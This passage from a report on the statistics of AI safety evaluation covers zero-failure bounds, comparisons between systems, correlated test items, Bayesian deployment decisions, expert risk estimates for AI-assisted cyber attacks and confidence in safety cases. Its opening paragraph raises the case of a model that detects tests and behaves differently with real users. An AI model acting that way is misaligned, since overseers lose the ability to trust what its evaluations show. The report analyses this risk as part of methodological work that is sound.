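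More trials may not help if a model can tell that it is being tested. Kaur argues that if the model uses one strategy for all the tests it detects, more trials mostly repeat the evidence about that strategy. The agent could then complete 100,000 test sessions without a failure and still behave differently with real users.

### Comparing two systems

Showing that one system is safer than another takes many more trials than bounding the failure rate of a single system. According to Kaur, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 would take about 3,679 prompts for each system. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 for one system takes only 299 prompts with no failures. At the running example's rates, detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 37,000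 sessions for each version.

A regulator also cannot rank two systems by their bounds. Suppose a rival developer tests its agent in 600 sessions and sees no failures. The rival agent's 95% bound is about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the first agent. Neither agent failed, so the bounds differ only because the first agent was tested in more sessions.

The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that a new version is no worse. A test on AdvBench would detect a halving of the failure rate from 1 in 100 only 23% of the time, so a developer that found no difference would have learned little. To claim that an update did not reduce safety, the developer has to state how large an increase in failures it would tolerate and then show that any increase was smaller.

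Developers can compare two systems more precisely by giving both the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that comparing results task by task cancels out this shared difficulty. Even so, a small gap is often weak evidence that one model is better. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

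### Claiming that a dangerous capability is absent

Developers often want to report that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a protected computer network. No number of failed attempts can prove this, though a single success would disprove it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) therefore replaces the claim with one about how often the model succeeds. The evaluator sets a threshold and starts from the hypothesis that the model's success rate is at least that high. The evaluator may call the capability absent only if the results would be improbable under that hypothesis. At the 5% level, this means checking that the exact upper bound is below the threshold.

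Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered. A test is underpowered if it has little chance of supporting a claim even when the claim is true. For example, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts can never show that a model succeeds less than 1 time in 100, because even if every attempt fails, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3%.

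They also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops once it is high or low enough to decide whether the capability is present. They report that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

The agent developer could not save that much. An unsafe agent has more than a 5% chance of completing any run shorter than 2,995 sessions without a failure, so no valid test at this level can certify the agent sooner. Sequential testing saves more when the alternative is a fixed plan that allows some failures. For instance, a plan that allows two failures needs 6,294 sessions, and a sequential test could stop well before that if the early sessions had no failures. A sequential test can also stop early when an agent keeps failing.

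Many evaluations test several capabilities, and each test adds a chance of error. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, ten independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly clear at least one of them 40% of the time. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten would be run at the 0.5% level. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the number of clean trials required per capability would less than double, from 2,995 to 5,296.

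Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a version of this correction and another based on the Simes test, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard further down the list. Simes is more likely to detect a real effect, but it relies on assumptions about how the tests are related. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends the simpler Bonferroni method because it gives a valid interval for every measure and sample sizes that anyone can verify. Both features are useful to an auditor, but the method has lower power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation with 3 real effects in which the Bonferroni correction detected only about 1.3 on average.

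Whether a developer needs to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. If it may deploy a model only if the model passes all ten tests, it can run each test at the 5% level without a correction. A model with even one capability above its threshold would have at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. The developer needs a correction if it wants 95% confidence that all ten published bounds hold, or if it plans to advertise whichever tests the model passes.

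A report should also allow for an unclear result. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems that support high-stakes decisions, applies a related correction to eight criteria and uses an "inconclusive" verdict when the confidence interval includes the threshold. Without that option, a developer may be tempted to report a small test with no failures as a pass.

Even a well-designed test measures only how often the model succeeded under the evaluator's methods. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but real users may get more out of it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which gaps in testing lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute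 (AISI) accepts the argument that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability as a good one for systems with low capabilities, if the developer can show that it tried properly to draw those capabilities out. AISI becomes less confident in this argument as test results approach the danger threshold.

### When trials share a source

The formulas above assume independent trials, but test sets often contain groups of similar items. Suppose the agent developer wrote 300 scenarios and produced ten variants of each by changing names and wording. If the agent handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so the 3,000 sessions contain less information than 3,000 unrelated ones.

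The usual adjustment is to divide the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which gives the effective number of trials. Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the developer's 3,000 sessions are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones.

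The correlation, ρ, varies widely between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it in two sets of real evaluation results. For school mathematics problems generated from templates, ρ was about 0.74 for the one small model tested. For programming tasks drawn from 12 software projects, it was typically about 0.04. The table applies both values to the running example.

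| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of trials | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.037, as for the programming tasks | 1.33 | 2,250 | 1 in 750 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,580 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.74, as for the mathematics templates | 7.66 | 390 | 1 in 130 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Qiu also showed that when 100 mathematics problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score just 51% of the time. Anthropic reports that standard errors on popular evaluations can be more than three times as large once the calculation allows for related questions. If the standard error tripled, 3,000 trials would give only as much precision as about 330 independent ones.

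Inserting the effective number into the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate. For ρ = 0.1, the model gives a bound of about 1 in 700, while the approximation gives a more cautious bound of 1 in 530.

The bigger difficulty is finding ρ. A clean run has no failures, so it cannot show whether failures tend to occur in the same scenarios, and the developer has to get the figure from somewhere else. On the programming tasks, Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread in a typical new system's scores to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The agent developer could similarly use results from earlier agents that did fail, but should not simply reuse 0.037, because wrong answers to programming tasks may not cluster in the same way as unsafe actions.

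If the developer has no suitable data, it can count each scenario as one trial. With 300 scenarios and no failures, the bound is about 1 in 100. This bound is valid however strong the correlation is, as long as the developer chose the scenarios independently. It is also ten times weaker than the claim in the confidence statement, so an auditor should ask where the sessions came from before checking any other part of the calculation.

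### Repeated looks and discarded runs

A developer can also weaken the bound by deciding when to stop after seeing the results. Suppose one of the first 3,000 sessions fails. The developer knows that one failure in 4,742 sessions would also support a claim of 1 in 1,000, so it runs another 1,742 and sees no more failures. Either sample size would have been fine if the developer had chosen it in advance. But an agent that really fails once in 1,000 sessions now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and more extensions would raise it further.

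Some early looks at the results are harmless. If the plan allows no failures, the developer can stop at the first failure and report that the agent did not pass. The developer can also schedule two looks in advance and apply a 2.5% standard at each, in which case the agent would need 3,688 sessions without a failure to pass at the first look.

Some statistical methods remain valid however often someone checks the data. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, these methods generally have less power as a result. At any given sample size, they detect a real effect less often than a test planned for exactly that size. A fixed plan is usually simpler and cheaper for a developer that can choose its sample size beforehand.

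Discarding whole runs has a similar effect to extending them, as the earlier example of five runs showed. An evaluator can correct for this by reporting all the runs together or by setting a stricter standard for each. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, keeping the chance of false certification below 1% requires about 4,600 clean trials, the figure Kaur gives. With five attempts at that standard, an unsafe agent would have at most a 5% chance of passing any of them.

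When a developer patches an agent after a failure and tests it again, the regulator needs to know how many versions the developer tested, even if the final version had no failures. It seems reasonable to restart the failure count after a patch, because the earlier failures came from a different version. But some patches have no effect, and a developer that keeps patching and retesting until it gets a run without failures may only have been lucky.

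### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

Developers can run the same test items many times, which raises the question of what they can learn from the extra runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. The report concerns accuracy, but the distinction applies equally to failure rates.

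Suppose the agent developer runs each of 300 fixed scenarios ten times, with no failures. It can claim an average failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on those scenarios, but it may be able to claim only 1 in 100 for the wider population they came from, because it has tested just 300 of them. Running each scenario 100 times would improve the first bound to 1 in 10,000 but might not improve the second. A regulator will almost always care about the bound for the wider population, since users will bring their own tasks.

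Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of difficult science questions, varied reasoning tasks and general knowledge in many languages. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the common method of averaging the scores and dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions. These intervals are wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not in the wider population, so a developer could honestly report an improvement that would not carry over to new questions.

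The study also used generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. They can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. On two of the reasoning tasks, a group of models scored about 83% on average. On questions about small tables of data, their results tended to be consistent across attempts at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the results varied more from one attempt to the next. If the results of a safety test varied mainly between scenarios, the developer would learn more from writing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

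### Inputs the test left out

Even the wider population consists of items similar to those in the test, and real users may bring different ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats whether test items resemble real use as a question that comes before calculating intervals. Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and described their preliminary findings as consistent with field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark results and their performance in actual use.

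Kaur measured one such difference by comparing the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not resemble ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks, which their designers were trying to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

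A clean test result alone does not bound the failure rate in deployment, but the developer can calculate a bound if it knows how common the requests missing from its test are. Suppose 1% of real sessions will involve a kind of task that the simulated users never tried. In the worst case the agent fails in all of them, so the bound for deployment is the tested bound plus roughly 1%, which comes to about 1.1%, or 1 in 91 sessions. Another million simulated sessions would barely change this figure, but testing a few hundred sessions of the missing kind could bring it down to about 1 in 900.

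## Estimating risk for the developer's own decision

To decide whether to release its agent, a developer has to combine the test result with its prior and with how bad each possible mistake would be. Finding defensible figures for this calculation is much harder than doing the arithmetic, which takes only a few lines.

In the running example so far, an acceptable agent is one that fails once in a million sessions, which is a demanding standard. Suppose the developer relaxes it to 1 in 10,000 and keeps 1 in 1,000 as the rate for an unsafe agent. Suppose it also rechecks its records and finds that two of its ten comparable earlier agents were unsafe, rather than one. That raises its prior probability that the new agent is unsafe from 10% to 20%.

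### From odds to a decision

A 20% prior probability that the agent is unsafe equals prior odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An unsafe agent would complete 3,000 sessions without a failure 5.0% of the time, and an acceptable one 74.1% of the time. Dividing 5.0% by 74.1% gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.067, and multiplying that by the prior odds gives posterior odds of about 0.017, or 1 to 60. The clean run therefore cuts the probability that the agent is unsafe from 20% to about 1.7%.

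Whether 1.7% is low enough depends on the costs. The rule that Kaur uses is to deploy when the expected loss from deploying is no greater than the expected loss from waiting. Writing q for the posterior probability that the agent is unsafe, the condition is

q × (cost of deploying an unsafe agent) ≤ (1 − q) × (cost of delaying an acceptable agent)

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) and by the cost of deploying an unsafe agent leaves the posterior odds on the left. The right-hand side becomes 1 divided by the loss ratio, L:

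q / (1 − q) ≤ 1 / L

If the extra harm would cost $500 million and a needless delay would cost $5 million, the loss ratio is still 100. The expected loss is about $8.3 million from deploying and about $4.9 million from waiting, so the developer should hold the agent back.

Suppose only half of that harm would fall on the developer, because many of the people affected would never claim compensation. A developer that counted only its own losses would use a loss ratio of 50. Its expected loss from deploying would be about $4.1 million, and it would release the agent. The test, the prior and the 1.7% are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on whose losses the developer counts.

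The developer can also work out, before it runs any sessions, how strong the evidence will have to be. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the condition for deploying becomes

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

With prior odds of 0.25, this evidence threshold is 0.04 for a loss ratio of 100 and 0.08 for a loss ratio of 50. The 3,000 clean sessions gave 0.067, which is between the two thresholds. The number of clean sessions a threshold requires is the natural logarithm of the threshold divided by the natural logarithm of (1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0001).

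| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable probability that the agent is unsafe | Evidence threshold | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.4 | 1,018 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.08 | 2,805 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 3,575 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 6,132 |

The number of clean trials needed also depends on how far apart the two failure rates are. Kaur considers a regulator that starts from even odds and has a loss ratio of 100. If an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 trials and an acceptable system fails half as often, the regulator needs 9,204 clean trials. With the tenfold gap in the running example, it would need 5,115.

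A single failure would have changed the result sharply. If one of the 3,000 sessions had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.67 and the probability that the agent is unsafe about 14%. The evidence would still have slightly favoured an acceptable agent, since an unsafe one would fail three times on average. But at a loss ratio of 100, the developer would have needed about 6,130 sessions in total, with only that one failure, before it could deploy.

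The rule compares deploying now with holding back, but the developer could also keep testing. Suppose the developer uses the loss ratio of 100 and runs another 3,000 sessions. Given its current beliefs, there is a 73% chance that none will fail, in which case the probability that the agent is unsafe would drop to about 0.1% and deploying would clearly be better. If any session failed, the developer would hold the agent back. On average, the extra test would save about $3.2 million compared with holding back now, so it is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of the further delay.

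Even an acceptable agent would now take about 1,000 unsafe actions a year. The rule leaves this harm out because it counts only the extra harm from an unsafe agent. Someone has to decide separately whether the agent's benefits justify this harm.

### Estimating failure rates from uneven data

Two grades are too few to describe real agents, whose failure rates can vary by task. One agent might fail once in 3,000 sessions overall but once in 50 when it handles payments. A developer can account for this by estimating a distribution of failure rates and averaging the expected harm over it.

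*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package for such estimates, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluation results usually come in layers, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within topics and topics within domains. HiBayES fits a single statistical model to all the layers. For pass-or-fail tasks, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the model sets the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], equal to a sum of effects, such as one each for the AI system, the domain and the question. The analyst chooses a prior for each effect, and the software calculates the posteriors.

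In such a model, the estimate for each group of results also draws on results from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of sessions on most kinds of task, but in 2 of the 20 sessions that involve payments. On their own, those 20 sessions suggest a failure rate of 10%. If the other kinds of task are similar enough to one another for their average to carry as much weight as 100 sessions, the pooled estimate for payments is 3 failures in 120 sessions, or 2.5%.

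According to Luettgau and colleagues, pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points. This is useful because a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. But pooling can also hide an unusually dangerous group of tasks, which is what a developer doing safety work is looking for. If payments really are ten times as dangerous as other tasks, the pooled estimate of 2.5% is much too low. It seems wise to report the raw counts for any high-stakes group beside the pooled estimate, and to run more sessions where the two disagree.

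Luettgau and colleagues also show with an example why a developer needs the posterior distribution as well as the score. If a developer decides to worry about any model that answers more than 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly, then, taken literally, a model scoring 24.9% is harmless and one scoring 25.1% is risky, though few people would treat the two differently. With 1,000 questions and a flat prior, the probability that the true score exceeds 25% would be about 48% for the first model and 54% for the second. Under the decision rule, the developer would hold back both models at any loss ratio above about 1.1.

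The method is harder to use than a conventional test. Luettgau and colleagues rate its quality control as difficult because the analyst has to check that the calculation has converged and that the conclusions are valid. Even when both checks pass, the estimates depend heavily on the prior or on data from earlier agents.

### From benchmark results to real-world harm

A model like this estimates how often a system succeeds or fails in tests, but to apply the decision rule, the developer must also estimate how much harm a failure would cause. When the harm would come from people misusing AI, there may be no past cases, so developers have to ask experts for estimates. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried this for cyber attacks.

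In a small pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*) asked cybersecurity experts how much an AI model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware, one step in an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI.

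The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with other experts and then revised it.

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with 2024 models such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The lower range applies to those older models, so a developer should not use it for a current one.

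The estimates behind these ranges differed clearly between two groups of experts. Seven experts completed the exercise, though the researchers later excluded two for misunderstanding the question. For a task that had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, the seven final estimates ranged from 27% to 45%. All four members of one group gave at least 35%, while all three members of the other gave at most 28%. The more worried group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a capable model. The other group argued that self-contained exercises are a poor guide to real malware development, which involves many connected problems.

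This disagreement is larger than it looks, because the developer cares about the increase over 25%. An expert who answers 27% attributes 2 percentage points to the AI model, while one who answers 45% attributes 20. If everything else in the attack stayed the same, their estimates of the extra damage would differ by a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues think more hacking exercises would not resolve such a dispute, and they recommend tests closer to real harm, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model.

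SaferAI then applied the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable attackers. In each, the expected annual damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

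The probability of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete several steps and each depends on the one before. Errors therefore multiply, so a developer that set each of the four main factors at twice its true value would overstate the damage by a factor of 16.

For each factor, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The researchers then simulated the annual damage many times, drawing all the values in each simulation from one expert's answers. The resulting distribution of possible damage reflects the disagreement between experts.

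Finding enough experts was difficult, and only nine of the 43 the researchers approached took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

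In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. After the factors were multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they appeared to lower it. The language model's written reasons included the possibility that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attacks without AI, which pulled the averages down. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came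 from the method.

The human estimates had problems too. Experts whose guesses are far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, but some of the nine did not. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, which they seem to have overlooked. The scenarios also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards, both of which could make the results too high. On the other hand, the experts may have given too little weight to rare, catastrophic attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

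### Confidence in a whole safety case

A risk estimate also depends on claims about how the developer will behave, such as whether it would switch off a dangerous model. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence such claims deserve, using the fragment of a cyber misuse case mentioned earlier. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It had seven components: three pieces of evidence, an assumption about each, and an assumption linking the three steps.

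They gave the components illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90% and combined the levels in two ways. Multiplying them, which assumes the components are independent, gave about 17%. The more cautious "sum of doubts" method treats each component's shortfall from 100% as a doubt and subtracts the total of the doubts from 100%. The doubts added up to 150%, so this method gave no confidence in the claim.

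This is why 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% in each of the seven components. A complete safety case would have many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify such high confidence, particularly in claims about the future. One claim in the example is that the developer will take the model offline within a day of finding that it is no longer safe, even though this would cost it money.

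As an experiment, they obtained probabilities for doubts of this kind from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested the panel on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and found it better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The panel's estimate of the chance that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns was 67%, with a standard deviation of only 6 percentage points over ten runs. An auditor could repeat this procedure, but the answer may still be wrong, because copies of one model can make the same mistake and few general forecasting questions resemble a question about how an AI company would behave under pressure.

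People who work on safety cases tend to distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure.

The totals are low partly because the claim fails if any component of the argument fails. A developer could raise the total by making separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. The developer could also make a more modest claim, such as "the probability of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1%", which may be easier to support than "the model poses no unacceptable risk". Barrett and colleagues raise both ideas as topics for further work.

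For now, they would use the figures to compare options rather than rely on the total. In their example, removing a doubt about how quickly the developer detects attacks raises overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing a doubt about the shutdown procedure raises it only to 20%. If both take similar effort, the developer should start with detection, even if it doesn't trust any of the three totals.

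### What to show executives

Barrett and colleagues propose a chart for the executive who approves a release. It separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence level. Scientific agreement here means that outsiders with different incentives, such as regulators, have reviewed the case thoroughly. Their sample chart for the cyber case shows a low numerical confidence level, which they expect would lead the executive to ask questions.

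A short text should accompany the chart and define its terms. For instance, the agent developer, with its loss ratio of 100, could define "unacceptable risk" as a probability above 1% of causing $500 million in extra harm. An executive could then see at once that an estimate of 1.7% is too high. The evaluator may also state why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they investigated and what would prove the claim wrong.

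Barrett and colleagues advise giving the probability that harm will occur, because giving the probability that it will not may encourage people to take risks. They also prefer a curve of possible losses to a single figure, though their analysis could not produce one. Developers should test these materials on the kind of people who will use them, and someone other than the designers should run the test.

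### Are soft estimates worth making?

A developer still has to decide whether to deploy, even if it refuses to estimate these quantities. If it starts from a 20% prior and deploys after 3,000 clean sessions, it is acting as though an unsafe release would be at most about 60 times as bad as a delay. If it writes this assumption down, its colleagues and auditors can challenge it.

Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their cyber estimates. Specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is harder with purely qualitative ratings. The pilot study is a small example, because the gap between 28% and 35% came from a dispute about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks. Murray and colleagues also point out that current safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which do not measure risk, so a developer cannot tell how much its safeguards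 reduce it. The nuclear and aviation industries moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment over decades, partly for reasons like these.

The main objection is that the results look more precise than they are, and an executive may remember the figures but forget the caveats. The 1.7% for the agent uses a prior based on ten earlier agents. Two of those ten were unsafe, which is compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The $500 million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, judging by the gap between the human and simulated experts on ransomware.

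Varying the inputs within a plausible range shows whether the decision depends on them. This is more useful than rounding the figure to "about 2%", which makes it look less exact but doesn't change the uncertainty. In the running example, raising the loss ratio from 50 to 100 changes the decision from deploying to not deploying, so the developer should tell its executives that the choice is close.

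If the developer is unsure whether the loss ratio is 100 or 1,000, it can also run 6,132 sessions instead of 3,575, and a clean result would justify deployment in either case. The number of clean sessions needed rises with the logarithm of the loss ratio, so each tenfold increase in the possible harm adds only about 2,560 sessions. However, an acceptable agent would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in the longer test.

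## Why the two statements can point different ways

The agent developer can use the same 3,000 clean sessions to report either an upper bound of almost 10,000 unsafe actions a year or a mean of fewer than 100. Both calculations can be correct. The figures differ partly because of the developer's prior and partly because one is a bound and the other is a mean.

### Bounds, means and priors

So far the developer's prior has covered only two failure rates, while a confidence bound allows for all of them. To compare the two on equal terms, the developer can spread its belief over every rate from 0 to 100% with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). This prior represents roughly what someone would know after seeing *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials, so *a* + *b* is called the prior effective sample size. After *n* more trials without a failure, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n). An expected-loss calculation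 uses this mean because multiplying it by the number of sessions gives the expected number of failures.

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. With this prior, the 95% credible bound of 9,977 unsafe actions a year almost equals the confidence bound of 9,981. But the posterior mean is 1 in 3,002, or about 3,300 a year. Both Bayesian figures use the same data and prior, so this threefold gap comes entirely from reporting a bound instead of a mean.

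Now suppose the developer starts from a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, as if it had already watched 100,000 sessions with a nearly identical agent and seen one failure. The mean falls to about 97 a year, and the credible bound falls to 291, again three times the mean. The ratio of 9,981 to 97 is about 103. A factor of 3 comes from reporting a bound instead of a mean, and the remaining factor of 34 comes from the change of prior.

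The table shows the number of unsafe actions per year under five priors. The last is the two-grade prior from the developer's decision, with a 20% chance that the agent fails once in 1,000 sessions and an 80% chance that it fails once in 10,000.

| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after the test | 95% credible bound after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 5 million | 3,331 | 9,977 |
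| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 5 million | 1,666 | 6,400 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,488 |
| Beta(1, 99,999) | 100 | 97 | 291 |
| Two grades | 2,800 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

Statisticians use both of the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible, yet one gives twice the mean of the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that such priors generally disagree when a test finds no failures. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan, which caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 1.8%, but other supposedly neutral priors can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues instead fitted a prior to the old agent's known risk of 0.15% and got a bound of 0.11%.

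More data would usually reduce such disagreements, but rare failures provide little data. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) notes that when engineers have never observed an event, the estimate is highly sensitive to the prior, and they often have little knowledge to justify one.

The choice of figure can change the decision. An unsafe agent's $500 million of extra harm is about $50,000 per unsafe action. At that rate, the confidence bound corresponds to about $500 million of extra harm a year, the uniform-prior mean to $167 million and the Beta(1, 99,999) mean to just under $4.9 million. If holding the agent back costs $5 million, only the last figure favours deployment.

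### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of safety

Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents to a regulator. Half are unsafe and fail once in 1,000 sessions on average, while the other half are acceptable and fail once in 10,000. To pass, an agent has to complete 3,000 sessions without a failure. About 25 of the 500 unsafe agents (5%) and about 370 of the 500 acceptable agents (74%) pass. So about 6% of the agents that pass (25 of 395) are unsafe.

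If 900 of the 1,000 agents are unsafe, about 45 of them pass, along with about 74 of the 100 acceptable agents. Now 38% of the passing agents are unsafe. The developer of every passing agent could truthfully write "at 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000".

The false certification rate, which is the share of unsafe agents that pass, is 5% in both cases, as the developers promised. The regulator wants to know how many of the passing agents are unsafe, and for that it needs to know what share of the submitted agents are unsafe. A developer cannot learn this from its own logs, though a regulator could estimate it over time from incidents involving agents it had approved.

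The answer also depends on how often the unsafe agents fail. The 38% figure holds if they all fail in exactly 1 in 1,000 sessions, the rate at which the test is least likely to catch them. If they failed once in 500 sessions instead, only about 2 of the 900 would pass, and about 3% of the passing agents would be unsafe. A pass is therefore least reassuring to a regulator when many developers submit agents that are only slightly too dangerous.

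### The risk beyond the bound

A 95% bound also does not show how far above it the failure rate could be, which is why the mean is higher than the credible bound in the last row of the table. After the test, the developer assigns 98% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so the 95% bound is 1,000 failures a year. The remaining probability that the rate is ten times higher raises the mean but does not affect the bound.

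Now take a reader who gives a 95% probability to "below 1 in 1,000" and can say only "below 1 in 10" if that turns out to be wrong. The probability of failure in the next session could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595

This is about 0.6%, six times the stated bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. The calculation follows a general formula that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose for safety-critical systems in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Their example is a claimed failure probability of 1 in a billion, held with 99% confidence. If the true probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000 when the claim is wrong, the overall risk could be about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure.

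An agent that failed in 1 of 10 sessions would almost never complete 3,000 clean ones by luck, so a reader who still suspects a failure rate that high must suspect a fault in the test itself, such as scoring software that misses some unsafe actions. The 95% confidence level holds only if the test has no such faults. Kaur lists assumptions of this kind as separate conditions for a valid evaluation, and Barrett and colleagues include assumptions about the operating environment among the doubts that remain in a safety case.

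Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to catastrophic risks. The probability an expert calculates is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over 1 in a million. Flaws are common enough to take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, largely from rounding and transcription.

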